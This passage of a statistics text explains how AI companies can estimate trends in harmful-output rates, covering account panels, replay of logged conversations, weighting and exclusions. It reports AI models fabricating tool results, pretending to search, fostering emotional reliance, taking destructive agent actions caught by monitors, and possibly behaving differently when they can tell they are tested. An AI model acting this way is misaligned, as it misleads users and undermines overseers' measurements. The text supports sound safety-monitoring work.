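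An account panel is still useful for studying users. It can show whether the same users keep receiving harmful replies, or whether a model is encouraging someone's dependence on it over several weeks. A random sample of replies can't show either. If the company has to sample accounts anyway, it should keep many of them from one period to the next, because at 20 replies per account, raising the overlap from zero to 75% cuts the variance of the estimated change by more than a third.

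Following accounts also puts users' privacy at risk. Unlike a random sample of replies, which needs no record of who received them, an account panel needs a lasting identifier that links each person's replies from week to week. The grader also usually has to read the conversation that led up to each reply. At 20 replies a week for eight weeks, the file on one person would hold 160 excerpts from private conversations. Replacing the account name with a random code only partly solves this, because people mention their jobs, families and illnesses in the text. In their study of ChatGPT traffic, Williams and colleagues automatically removed account-linked identifiers before using any conversation, which would rule out an account panel. A company that wanted one could keep each account for only a few weeks and then delete the link between its replies.

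### Two models, the same openings

With replay, the company draws openings from the log and has both the old and the new model answer each one. Since both models answer exactly the same openings, the overlap is complete. Suppose that out of 100,000 openings, the old model gives a harmful reply to 100 and the new one to 120, including 60 openings where both do:

| | New model harmful | New model harmless | Total |
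| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model harmful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Old model harmless | 60 | 99,840 | 99,900 |
| Total | 120 | 99,880 | 100,000 |

Only the 100 openings where the models differ affect the estimated change. The difference is +1 for 60 of them, −1 for 40, and 0 for every other opening. Its variance per opening is 100/100,000 − (20/100,000)², or about 0.0010. If each model had answered its own random set of openings, the variance would be about 0.0022, as in the earlier calculation for independent samples. Pairing reduces the variance to 45.5% of the unpaired figure, so detecting the rise requires grading about 196,000 replies from each model instead of 431,000.

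The gain from pairing depends on the 60 openings where both models fail, and such openings will be common only if the harm is concentrated in a small number of openings. Replies are random, so even the same model run twice won't fail on exactly the same openings. Suppose a rate of 100 per 100,000 comes from 200 openings that each have a 50% chance of a harmful reply. Two runs of that model would both fail on about 50 openings, and pairing would halve the variance. If the same rate comes from 10,000 openings with a 1% chance each, both runs would fail on only about one, and pairing would barely reduce the variance. In experiments by Angell and colleagues, many requests got a harmful reply only once in a great many attempts, which suggests that some harms are spread out in this way.

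Replay also changes the reason for rotating a sample. A statistical agency has to keep some households from month to month because it can't go back in time to interview new ones. A company that has kept last month's model can run it on this month's openings, so it can draw a fresh set of openings for every comparison and still have complete overlap. Keeping old openings is useful mainly for saving money, since last month's graded replies can be reused, and for comparisons with a model that is no longer available.

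The weights carry over unchanged. If opening i had inclusion probability πᵢ, and yᵢ and yᵢ′ are the old and new models' results on it, then

Σ (yᵢ′ − yᵢ)/πᵢ, summed over the sampled openings,

is a design-unbiased estimate of how many more harmful replies the new model would give if both models answered the whole log under the conditions of the replay. A company could use risk scores to choose the openings, but the available scores describe the opening or the old model's reply. Requests that only the new model handles badly will tend to have low scores and therefore very large weights.

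### OpenAI's replay of ChatGPT conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI ran the largest published test of replay, a method they call Deployment Simulation. They drew user messages uniformly from eligible ChatGPT traffic, so estimating the share of harmful replies requires no weights. They then had a different model from the original answer each conversation's opening. The 1.3 million conversations took place from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and roughly 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

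The grading covered 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine mostly concern misleading the user, for example by inventing the results of a tool or falsely claiming to have finished a task. For the main test, the team ran GPT-5.4 on openings from conversations with GPT-5.2 and recorded its rate of misbehaviour in each category as a forecast. They then compared these forecasts with its rates in live traffic from 7 to 21 days after its release. The team filed its first forecasts before the release and revised them afterwards to reflect a more realistic replay, but nobody looked at the live results until the revised forecasts were fixed.

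Some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4, live |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

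Replay's forecast was very accurate for lying about tools, which became three times as common. But it predicted a large fall in fabricated facts, which rose instead.

The result most favourable to replay is that it usually predicted the direction of large changes. Across three releases, thirteen rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's challenging prompts, which come from conversations where earlier models had failed, did so for 7 (54%). Three of their six misses were ties in the extremism category, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test gave no direction. On the other ten changes, replay was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven, a modest lead on very few cases. Still, the challenging prompts did not register a fivefold rise in extremism in live traffic under GPT-5.4,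 which is a serious weakness.

The assumption that each rate would stay where it had been under the previous model was much harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, replay gave the better forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but it did no better overall on the team's main score, which measures the probability each forecast gave to the counts later observed. Common behaviours have the most influence on this score. Replay's biggest success, on lying about tools, and its biggest failure, on fabricated facts, nearly cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

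Replay had a smaller error than last period's rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. When a rate changes little, last period's rate is nearly right, so any constant error in the replay can make replay less accurate. OpenAI emphasises the categories with large changes because these matter most for a decision to release a model. But nobody knows before the release which categories those will be, so a company can't use replay for only those categories and last period's rate for the others.

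Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Some of these behaviours are about a hundred times as common as others, so last period's rates would probably have correlated with the live rates just as strongly.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, the pretended web searches that first appeared with GPT-5.1. A company relying on it would have expected the behaviour almost to disappear, but the behaviour tripled, and the live rate was about 21 times the forecast.

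### Separating a poor replay from a change in conversations

A forecast of this kind can go wrong in two ways. The conditions of the replay may differ from those of the live service, or people may talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with an additional run, in which GPT-5.4 answered openings from its own live conversations. The overall error is then the product of two factors:

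forecast / live rate = (GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's openings / GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's openings) × (GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's openings / live rate).

The model and the replay conditions are the same in the first factor, so it measures the shift in conversations. The second factor compares replay with live use for the same model and kind of conversation, so only the environment differs.

The two errors can cancel. Suppose GPT-5.4's live rate is 40 per 100,000, but its replay rate is 20 on its own openings and 30 on GPT-5.2's. The replay environment halves the rate, the older openings then raise it by half, and the resulting forecast of 30 is only 25% too low. An accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that the replay is realistic.

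In the OpenAI study, the replay environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that the replies were generated with a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since corrected. If so, the result is encouraging, because engineers can make a replay more realistic but can't stop people from changing what they ask. However, the comparison covers only two fairly similar models released a few months apart, and the team warns against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden expansion in what a model can do.

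Tools make a realistic replay harder. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one session, and each call can read or edit files that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. To test the imitation, they showed a judge model one real and one simulated ending of each session and asked which was real. At first, the judge chose the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

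A replayed opening also contains the old model's earlier replies, and the study generated only one new reply to each opening. If a harm builds up over a conversation, much of the build-up is already in the opening and comes from the old model. This may partly explain a large forecasting error on emotional reliance, where a model encourages a user to depend on it. The live rate rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000, but replay forecast 10.6. However, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the team's estimates in preliminary experiments.

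Old openings lose their value slowly. The team also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for openings from recent ChatGPT traffic. WildChat is in effect a panel that nobody has refreshed for years, but its replays still correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower live rate in a category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Outside auditors could use WildChat on models from several companies, though the team checked it only against ChatGPT.

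### Comparing one replay with another

If the replay environment makes every rate too low by a similar factor, comparing two replays removes most of the error. For harassment, GPT-5.2's live rate was 56.0 per 100,000 and replay forecast 36.5 for GPT-5.4, an apparent fall of 35%. But GPT-5.2's own replay rate was only 37.6, so the fall between the two replays was 3%. GPT-5.4's live rate turned out to be 63.4, 13% higher than GPT-5.2's. Both comparisons wrongly predicted a fall, but the fall between replays was much smaller.

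OpenAI has since adopted this comparison. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later family of models, compares a replay of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from about 50 to 70 per 100,000 replies, and unsafe replies about mental health fell by roughly 40%. The other categories showed no significant change. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and didn't correct for testing many categories, so it should expect up to one false alarm for every ten categories that haven't changed.

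Results in the same card suggest that pairing may help less in practice. OpenAI checked the realism of its replay by comparing GPT-5.5's live replies with new replies from GPT-5.5 to the same openings. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI ignored the pairing when it calculated error margins for this check, and found that including it made little difference. So few openings probably led to a harmful reply both times, in which case the 45.5% in the earlier example is optimistic for ChatGPT traffic. A company should measure how often both replies are harmful before it relies on pairing to cut its grading budget.

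According to the card, OpenAI samples conversations uniformly and replays the final reply in each. If that means the last reply in the logged conversation, earlier replies had no chance of selection, and weighting cannot correct for their omission. OpenAI also could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its replay system too much. Statistical agencies face the same problem when they change a questionnaire. Running the old and new versions side by side for one period would make it possible to link their results.

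The clearest published example of a paired comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, with both GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra. A monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 73 of Sol's replays and 34 of Astra's, or 135 and 63 per 100,000.

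Chance is a poor explanation for the difference of 39 flags, although the strength of the evidence depends on how often the monitor flagged both models on the same task. If it never did, the difference has a standard error of √107, or about 10.3, and is 3.8 standard errors from zero. If all 34 of Astra's flags were on tasks where Sol was also flagged, the standard error is √39, or about 6.2, and the difference is 6.2 standard errors from zero. The tasks all came from OpenAI staff, used at least one tool and had files that the company could reconstruct, so OpenAI treats the result as a signal about internal use, not a direct measure of safety for outside users. The result also depends on both models behaving in replay as they would in live work, which is less certain if a model can tell that it is being tested.

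There is some evidence from live use that such comparisons work. In a replay of internal coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol took more of these seriously objectionable actions than GPT-5.5. OpenAI later saw increases of similar size when it monitored Sol's use inside the company.

### A change of model and a change in what users receive

Live traffic can't show the effect of a new model this cleanly, because rates move even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, weekly rates varied more within a model's deployment than the rate changed from one deployment to the next. The change between deployments exceeded the variation within them only among the categories with the largest movements. The company also adjusted the model's standing instructions and other settings during each deployment, so the weekly variation doesn't come from users alone.

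Some of the variation between weeks is also sampling noise. The study had about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 over seven and a half weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. A behaviour that occurs in 20 of every 100,000 conversations would appear five or six times in a typical week, and a count that small can easily double or halve by chance. So a company that compares the week before a release with the week after has little basis for attributing the difference to the new model. Replay avoids this problem by giving both models the same openings.

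Measuring the harmful-output rate that users experienced still requires a sample of the replies the service sent, because nobody received the replayed replies. OpenAI describes its forecasts as rates of unsafe output from the model itself. On the live service, other safeguards scan certain conversations and can block an unsafe reply before the user sees it. People also change their requests when a new model arrives.

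The two methods can therefore produce opposite results without either being wrong. Suppose a live sample shows the rate of harmful replies rising from 100 to 120 per 100,000 after a release, while a replay of the earlier openings shows it falling from 100 with the old model to 80 with the new one. Users received harmful replies more often, but the new model handled the earlier requests better than the old one. If the replay was realistic, the rise came from new kinds of requests or something else in the service, and going back to the old model might well have raised the rate further.

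## When users, uses and models change between periods

A Horvitz-Thompson estimate for a given week is design-unbiased if every reply sent that week had a known, nonzero chance of selection. The proof uses only that week's replies and their inclusion probabilities, so the estimate is unbiased even if, since the week before, half the users have left, others have found new uses for the system, and the company has replaced the model.

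The estimated change is also unbiased, because the expected value of a difference is the difference of the expected values. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the true totals in two weeks, E(Ŷ₂ − Ŷ₁) = Y₂ − Y₁, however many units the two samples share. Dividing each estimated total by the number of replies in that week's log before subtracting gives the estimated change in the rate. A changing population therefore doesn't by itself cause bias, but the estimated change in what users received combines the effects of all causes.

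A company automatically meets the condition if it draws a fresh random sample of replies from a complete log every week, but it can easily violate the condition if it follows a panel of accounts.

### A panel without newcomers

Suppose a company selects 1 in 1,000 of its accounts in January and grades replies to the same accounts in June. Since January, many people have joined and no one has left.

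| | January | June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-standing accounts, share of replies | 100% | 80% |
| Long-standing accounts, harmful replies per 100,000 | 110 | 100 |
| New accounts, share of replies | none | 20% |
| New accounts, harmful replies per 100,000 | none | 200 |
| All accounts, harmful replies per 100,000 | 110 | 120 |
| Panel estimate, on average | 110 | 100 |

The true rate in June is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120. The rate has risen by 9%, but the panel shows a 9% fall because accounts opened after January had no chance of selection. Grading more outputs from the panel would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. With simple random samples, the company would need about 1.6 million grades per period to reliably detect a fall from 110 to 100.

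Rotation reduces this bias but doesn't necessarily remove it. Suppose the panel has four groups of equal size, each drawn from the accounts that existed at the time, and only the newest group was drawn late enough to include the new accounts. A new account then has a quarter of the usual chance of being in the panel. If the company weights all accounts equally, new accounts supply about 6% of the weighted replies instead of 20%, and the estimate averages 106, which still looks like a fall from 110. Giving the new accounts four times the weight brings the average back to 120 but increases the variance.

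Accounts that close are easier to handle, since they receive no replies and should count as zero. If 100 of a panel's 1,000 accounts close, and each account has a weight of 1,000, the other 900 correctly represent 900,000 open accounts. Treating the closed accounts as missing data would wrongly raise the remaining weights to about 1,111 and the estimate to a million open accounts. But an account whose owner withdraws permission to use the data still receives replies, so its data are missing, and counting it as zero would make the total too low.

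A ban also closes an account, sometimes only temporarily. Anthropic reports 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025, and 1,700 overturned bans. If a reinstated account was in the panel before the ban, it should return to its old place. All this assumes that the company did not ban the account because of what it found in the sample.

*Combining Cohorts in Longitudinal Surveys* (Carrillo and Karr, 2011) analyses the US National Science Foundation's Survey of Doctorate Recipients, a panel whose population keeps changing. About every two years, the survey's staff add a sample of people who have just earned doctorates. Participants leave the population if they move abroad, are institutionalised or pass the age limit of 75. The staff also drop some of the remaining participants to make room for new ones.

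Each person's weight is the inverse of their overall chance of being in the sample, which is the product of the chances at each stage. Someone with a 1 in 20 chance of selection after graduating and a 4 in 5 chance of being kept at the next wave has an overall chance of 1 in 25, so their weight is 25. If half the group is kept after that, the weight rises to 50. Carrillo and Karr prove that with such weights their estimating equations are design-unbiased for a population that gains and loses members at every wave. They also note that several published methods for estimating change from rotating samples assume a population with fixed membership, so a company can't safely use those formulas without checking whether that assumption holds.

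The doctorate survey's staff can sample new graduates separately because they have a nearly complete register of them. A chat service has a similar record of new accounts, because it stores the date each one was opened.

### Letting new accounts in at the same rate

Household surveys partly avoid the problem by sampling addresses instead of people. When a family moves out of a sampled home in the US Current Population Survey, interviewers question whoever moves in. People who have just arrived in the country can be selected as soon as they live at a listed address. The agency only needs to add newly built homes to the list.

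An account has no address, but a company can give it a *permanent random number*. Statistical agencies use such numbers to coordinate samples of businesses, which also open and close all the time. For accounts, the procedure could work like this:

1. A hash function turns each account's identifier into a number between 0 and 1. The result looks random, but the same identifier always gives the same number.
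2. The company chooses a selection window, such as 0.20000 to 0.20100. All accounts with numbers in the window are in the panel, which makes the inclusion probability 1 in 1,000.
3. Each week the window moves up by 0.00025, a quarter of its width. A quarter of the numbers leave, a quarter are new, and the overlap is about 75%.
4. A new account gets its number on the day it opens. If the number is in the current window, the account joins the panel immediately.

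Four accounts show the effect:

| Account's number | Opened | In the panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20010 | before the panel began | week 1 |
| 0.20080 | before the panel began | weeks 1 to 4 |
| 0.20110 | week 2 | weeks 2 to 5 |
| 0.20090 | week 3 | weeks 3 and 4 |

The last account joins halfway through the usual stay, much as a family might move into a sampled home between two interviews. In any week, an account opened hours ago has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled as one opened years ago. In the June example, new accounts would supply 20% of the replies on average, and the estimate would average 120.

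The company must also decide what counts as overlap. Numbers from 0.20025 to 0.20100 are in the window in both week 1 and week 2. To estimate the change, the company should compare all accounts in that range in week 1 with all accounts in that range in week 2, including those that opened or closed in between. If it compares only accounts that were open in both weeks, it repeats the January panel's mistake of leaving out newcomers. This choice matters even more for composite estimators such as the AK estimator, because they carry the measured change forward from period to period.

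Two windows can reproduce the American pattern, in which a unit is in the sample for four periods, out for eight and in again for four. The second window follows 0.003 behind the first, which is 12 weeks at this speed, so an account spends four weeks in the first window, eight in neither and four in the second.

The hash should depend on a secret key, or someone could work out which accounts the company is watching. Changing the key gives every account a new number and replaces almost the whole panel at once. Someone who closes an account and opens another also gets a new number, which is correct if the population consists of accounts but not if it consists of people.

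A *supplementary sample* can include new accounts at a higher rate. For example, the company could select 1 in 250 of the accounts opened in the past month and give each a weight of 250. This would give a usable separate estimate for new accounts but would improve the overall estimate less. In the June example, Neyman allocation puts about 26% of the grades on new accounts, not much more than their 20% share of the traffic.

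### Units with several routes into the sample

The account panel is harder to weight if the company wants to know how many people received a harmful reply. Someone with three accounts has three chances of selection. The exact Horvitz-Thompson weight depends on the chance that at least one of those accounts enters the sample. Calculating that chance requires knowing each account's selection probability and how the three selections are related.

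The *weight share method* is simpler. If a person has L accounts, the weight is

(1/L) × Σ 1/πₐ, summed over that person's sampled accounts.

Account a contributes 1/πₐ with probability πₐ, so each account contributes 1 on average. Adding up a person's L accounts and dividing by L gives that person an average weight of 1. If the company selects 1 in 1,000 accounts, someone with a single account gets a weight of 1,000 when that account is sampled. Someone with two accounts gets 500 if one is sampled and 1,000 if both are. The company needs to know L, but it needs inclusion probabilities only for the sampled accounts.

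Household panels use this method when the people they follow move in with others. Suppose a recent immigrant moves in with two people who were both in the country when the agency drew its sample. Selecting either of those two would have brought the household into the panel, so the agency adds the weights of whichever of them it selected and divides by two. Everyone in the household, including the immigrant, gets the resulting weight. A household made up entirely of recent immigrants can enter the panel only through a supplementary sample.

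The same rule can combine an old panel with a new sample. Suppose the company keeps its January panel and in June selects another 1 in 1,000 from all current accounts. Accounts that existed in January could have been selected in either sample, so each appearance counts for 500. Newer accounts could have been selected only in June, so each counts for 1,000. Likewise, a conversation shared by four accounts could enter the sample through any of them, so each sampled participant adds 250 to its weight.

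The weak point is L, because the company will count a person twice if it doesn't realise that two accounts belong to them. To find out, it would have to link accounts by phone number, payment details or device, and then check all of a sampled person's accounts for harmful replies. For most purposes, it is probably better to report a rate per account and say so.

### Change of mix and change of rate

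Once the estimate includes everyone, the company still has to explain why it changed. In the June example, it rose by 10 per 100,000. The rate for long-standing accounts fell by 10, but new accounts added 20 because they make up 20% of traffic and their rate is 100 higher than that of long-standing accounts.

When the same groups exist in both periods, the usual method is to split the change into

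Σ (average rate × change in share) + Σ (average share × change in rate),

with both sums over the groups. The first sum is the effect of the changing mix and the second is the effect of changing rates within groups.

ChatGPT's traffic has changed enough for the mix to matter. Work made up 47% of consumer messages in June 2024 and 27% a year later. The harmful-output rates in this table are invented, and each message is assumed to get one reply:

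| | June 2024 | June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work, share of messages | 47% | 27% |
| Work, harmful replies per 100,000 | 20 | 18 |
| Other uses, share of messages | 53% | 73% |
| Other uses, harmful replies per 100,000 | 100 | 90 |
| All, harmful replies per 100,000 | 62.4 | 70.6 |

The rate fell by 10% in each group, but the overall rate rose by 13%. The shift in use towards the riskier group added 0.20 × 95 − 0.20 × 19 = 15.2 per 100,000. The lower rates within the groups subtracted 0.37 × 2 + 0.63 × 10 = 7.0, leaving a net rise of 8.2.

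Averaging the two periods is a convention. Using the 2024 rates to calculate the effect of the change in mix gives 16.0 and −7.8, and using the 2025 rates gives 14.4 and −6.2. The results are close enough here, but a company should fix its method in advance so that it can't choose the most flattering result.

Whether a shift counts as a change of mix or a change in rates within groups also depends on how the company defines the groups. Chatterji and colleagues found that most of ChatGPT's shift away from work came from changing use within each sign-up cohort, rather than from new users. The non-work share among the earliest users in their comparison followed the overall share very closely, so a panel without newcomers would have captured most of this shift. Splitting the change by account age would have attributed it to changing rates within groups, while splitting it by use would have classed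 it as a change of mix.

New features can quickly change how people use a product. Multimedia requests grew from 2% to just over 7% of ChatGPT messages between July 2024 and July 2025, with a large spike in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image-generation tools. Technical help fell from 12% to about 5%, possibly because programmers had moved to other products. If those programmers' conversations had unusually few harmful outputs, ChatGPT's harmful-output rate would rise after they left, even though OpenAI's products as a whole might be no more harmful.

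A company can also group replies by model version, since services usually offer several at once. But a newly released model has no rate in the earlier period, and users who choose it may ask for different things. Grouping can show how much of the change occurred in the new model's replies, but the company would have to compare models on the same conversation openings to learn how much of it the new model caused. Rates can also drift when the model stays the same, as Williams and colleagues saw within single deployments of ChatGPT.

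### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, gives a good estimate for one period but a much weaker estimate of the trend. It examines conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. For example, an AI might confirm a user's belief in a government plot against them.

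To estimate the level, the team analysed a random sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and found severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. This is a per-conversation rate, and the definition covers the user's behaviour as well as the AI's, so it isn't directly comparable with a rate of harmful replies.

At this sample size, chance would move the figure by only about 0.004 percentage points either way. Screening was a larger source of error. A small model first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, and in validation it kept almost 90% of those with moderate or severe signs of any problem studied. The rest had no chance of reaching the main classifier, so the published rates are probably somewhat low. The screening also deliberately excluded users with malicious intent.

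The December sample cannot show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. The team therefore used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of these with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The abstract reports an increase "over time" without mentioning that it comes from user feedback, though the introduction and main text do.

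The researchers chose how many rated interactions to take from each month, but users chose which conversations to rate. Nobody knows the chance that an ordinary conversation enters this data, and that chance may have changed. Suppose 1% of conversations have disempowerment potential all year, and users at first rate 2% of these and 2% of the others. Out of 100,000 conversations, the feedback data will contain 20 with disempowerment potential and 1,980 others, a share of 1%. Now suppose the model makes fewer basic mistakes, so users rate only 1% of the other conversations. The data will contain 20 conversations with disempowerment potential and 990 others, so the share rises to about 2%, even though it is still 1% among all conversations. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility, along with the possibility that users became more willing to discuss personal problems.

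The team checked whether a change in the mix of subjects could explain the increase. The six riskiest subject areas all grew as a share of the feedback data, but the rates within those areas also rose, so a shift between subjects can't fully explain it. The check doesn't rule out a change in who gives feedback, which could raise the rate within every subject. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months, and the team does not attribute it to any model.

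The December data suggest that changes in the mix of subjects could have a large effect on the overall rate. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. If ten percentage points of traffic moved from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.7 percentage points, even if the rate within each subject stayed the same.

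Anthropic could measure a real trend by repeating the December study every few months with the same classifier and keeping only the counts. The difference between the rates in two such samples would be an unbiased estimate of the change in the classifier-measured rate across eligible traffic.

### Traffic that the sample cannot include

Weighting cannot correct for replies that were never eligible for sampling. Williams and colleagues excluded OpenAI employees and users who had opted out of sharing their data. They also left out Temporary Chats, the Enterprise product, Codex and traffic through the API, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. Technical limits forced them to drop conversations with attached files, which could include questions about medical results or a contract. They say their rates best represent the traffic that remained.

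If a share q of all replies is ineligible, the overall rate is

(1 − q) × rate in eligible traffic + q × rate in ineligible traffic.

Suppose q, the share of replies excluded, is 30% and the measured rate is 100 per 100,000. If the excluded replies are harmful half as often as the rest, the overall rate is 85. If they are harmful three times as often, it is 160. The sample can't show which is closer to the truth.

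Changing exclusions distort a trend more than constant ones do. Suppose a service sends a million replies a week, 1,000 of them harmful, and all are eligible for sampling at first. Then some users with sensitive requests switch to temporary chats, which are excluded from sampling. This removes 50,000 replies a week from the eligible traffic, including 300 harmful ones. The measured rate falls from 100 to 74 per 100,000, though users receive the same replies as before. Williams and colleagues list privacy updates, which can change the data available for sampling, among the reasons past traffic may not match future traffic.

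A company should therefore publish the number of replies it excluded in each period and the reason for each exclusion. It can count these replies without reading them. Readers who saw a sudden rise in temporary chats would then know that a falling rate might not mean harmful outputs had become less common.

Some exclusions are also less necessary than they look. Microsoft's researchers sampled 105,000 business conversations with its Copilot assistant in February 2026, according to *AI in the Enterprise* (2026). They analysed the text in a system that staff could not see into, and exported only aggregate figures after a privacy review. They still left out educational institutions and data covered by Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe. The study examined how people use Copilot for work, but a similar system could run a harm classifier on business traffic if the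 contracts allowed it.

Traffic can also be missing by accident. About 133 million exchanges by Anthropic's contractors bypassed its bioweapon filters over eleven months, and anything that should have been flagged "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", according to the company's risk report as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

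### What outsiders can check

Researchers outside AI companies usually have to accept the sampling frame the companies choose. In 2026 Anthropic let three groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, design their own studies of about 250,000 Claude conversations each. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public independent studies on an AI company's usage data. The groups wrote the questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received only totals and summaries.

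Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot that included no Team, Enterprise or API customers and drew its coding conversations only from consumers who had opted in to data sharing. Each study had its own random sample from a period in April and May 2026, and the programme doesn't yet support research that follows conversations or users over time. METR's sample covered the weeks before and after the release of a new Claude model. The two periods can be compared, but any difference between them would combine the effect of the new model with the effects of any change in who used Claude and for what.

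Anthropic also reviewed the results before sharing them. It says it shared most of the evidence of misuse but altered or removed summaries covering 3% to 4% of conversations, mainly those that described how users had got around its safeguards. The Stanford group's paper, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), instead says that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations because they broke its usage policies, and that all the paper's statistics describe the rest. The difference hardly matters for a study of collaboration, but it would be crucial for a harmful-output rate. If 0.1% of conversations contained a harmful reply, all of them could be among those removed.

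Public data provide a partial check on AI companies' own reports of how people use their models. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, a project led by Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, a recent MIT Media Lab graduate. It combines seven existing datasets of conversations that users agreed to share. Reuel says of the companies' reporting that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". The project found that the companies' reports tend to miss differences in use between models, and even within a single model.

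For example, *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of the public WildChat conversations, notes that recent company reports on AI use don't mention erotic content, although other evidence shows that such use exists. The paper acknowledges that the companies may have counted it under a broader heading. A topic missing from a report may still be in the sample, and OpenAI's replay study did measure disallowed sexual content in ChatGPT's replies.

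The Observatory can show that a kind of use exists, but it can't estimate how common a harm is on any one service. Its data cover 85,633 exchanges by about 5,000 people with 52 models between 2023 and 2025. The users volunteered, so their inclusion probabilities are unknown, and Anthropic says public datasets lean towards casual use. The sample is also small, because at a rate of 100 per 100,000 it would contain about 86 harmful replies, or fewer than two per model on average.

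## When being sampled changes the reply

Every estimate so far has assumed that a reply would have been the same if nobody had sampled it. Horvitz-Thompson estimation allows a reply's content to affect its chance of selection, as long as the company knows that chance. But weighting can't correct for changes that selection causes in the reply itself.

In the million-reply example, harmful replies were far more likely to enter the sample, but this did not bias the estimate. The replies existed before the classifier read them, so sampling could not change them, and the company divided by the selection probabilities it had used. User reports also depend on what a reply contains, but nobody knows the probability that a given reply will be reported, so reports can't be weighted the same way.

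### What the estimate is centred on

To describe the harmful kind of dependence, each reply needs two values instead of one. Let Yᵢ(1) be 1 if reply i would be harmful when sampled, and let Yᵢ(0) be 1 if it would be harmful when not sampled. Statisticians call these *potential outcomes*, because only one of them ever happens. The grader sees Yᵢ(1) for every sampled reply, so the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is

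Ŷ = Σ ZᵢYᵢ(1)/πᵢ, summed over all N replies.

Only the Zᵢ are random, and the expected value of Zᵢ is πᵢ. So

E(Ŷ) = Σ πᵢYᵢ(1)/πᵢ = Σ Yᵢ(1).

The estimate's expected value is the number of harmful replies there would have been if the company had sampled every reply, and it does not depend on Yᵢ(0). Changing the weights would not fix this, because two services with the same Yᵢ(1) but different Yᵢ(0) would give the company exactly the same data, and the company could not tell them apart with any formula.

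Suppose replies are harmful at a rate of 80 per 100,000 when sampled, and the same replies would be harmful at 100 per 100,000 otherwise. With simple random samples from a very large log, the results would be:

| Replies graded | Average estimate per 100,000 | Standard error | Typical 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 80 | 28 | 25 to 135 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 8.9 | 62 to 98 |
| 1,000,000 | 80 | 2.8 | 74 to 86 |

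The smallest sample gives an interval that usually includes the true value, 100, but only because the interval is so wide. Grading more replies narrows the interval without correcting the bias in the estimate.

The rate that users experience is a weighted average of the rates for sampled and unsampled replies. If the company samples 1% of replies, it is 0.01 × 80 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.8. If the company sampled every reply, 80 would be correct because there would be no unsampled replies. The error comes from assuming that unsampled replies have the same rate as sampled ones.

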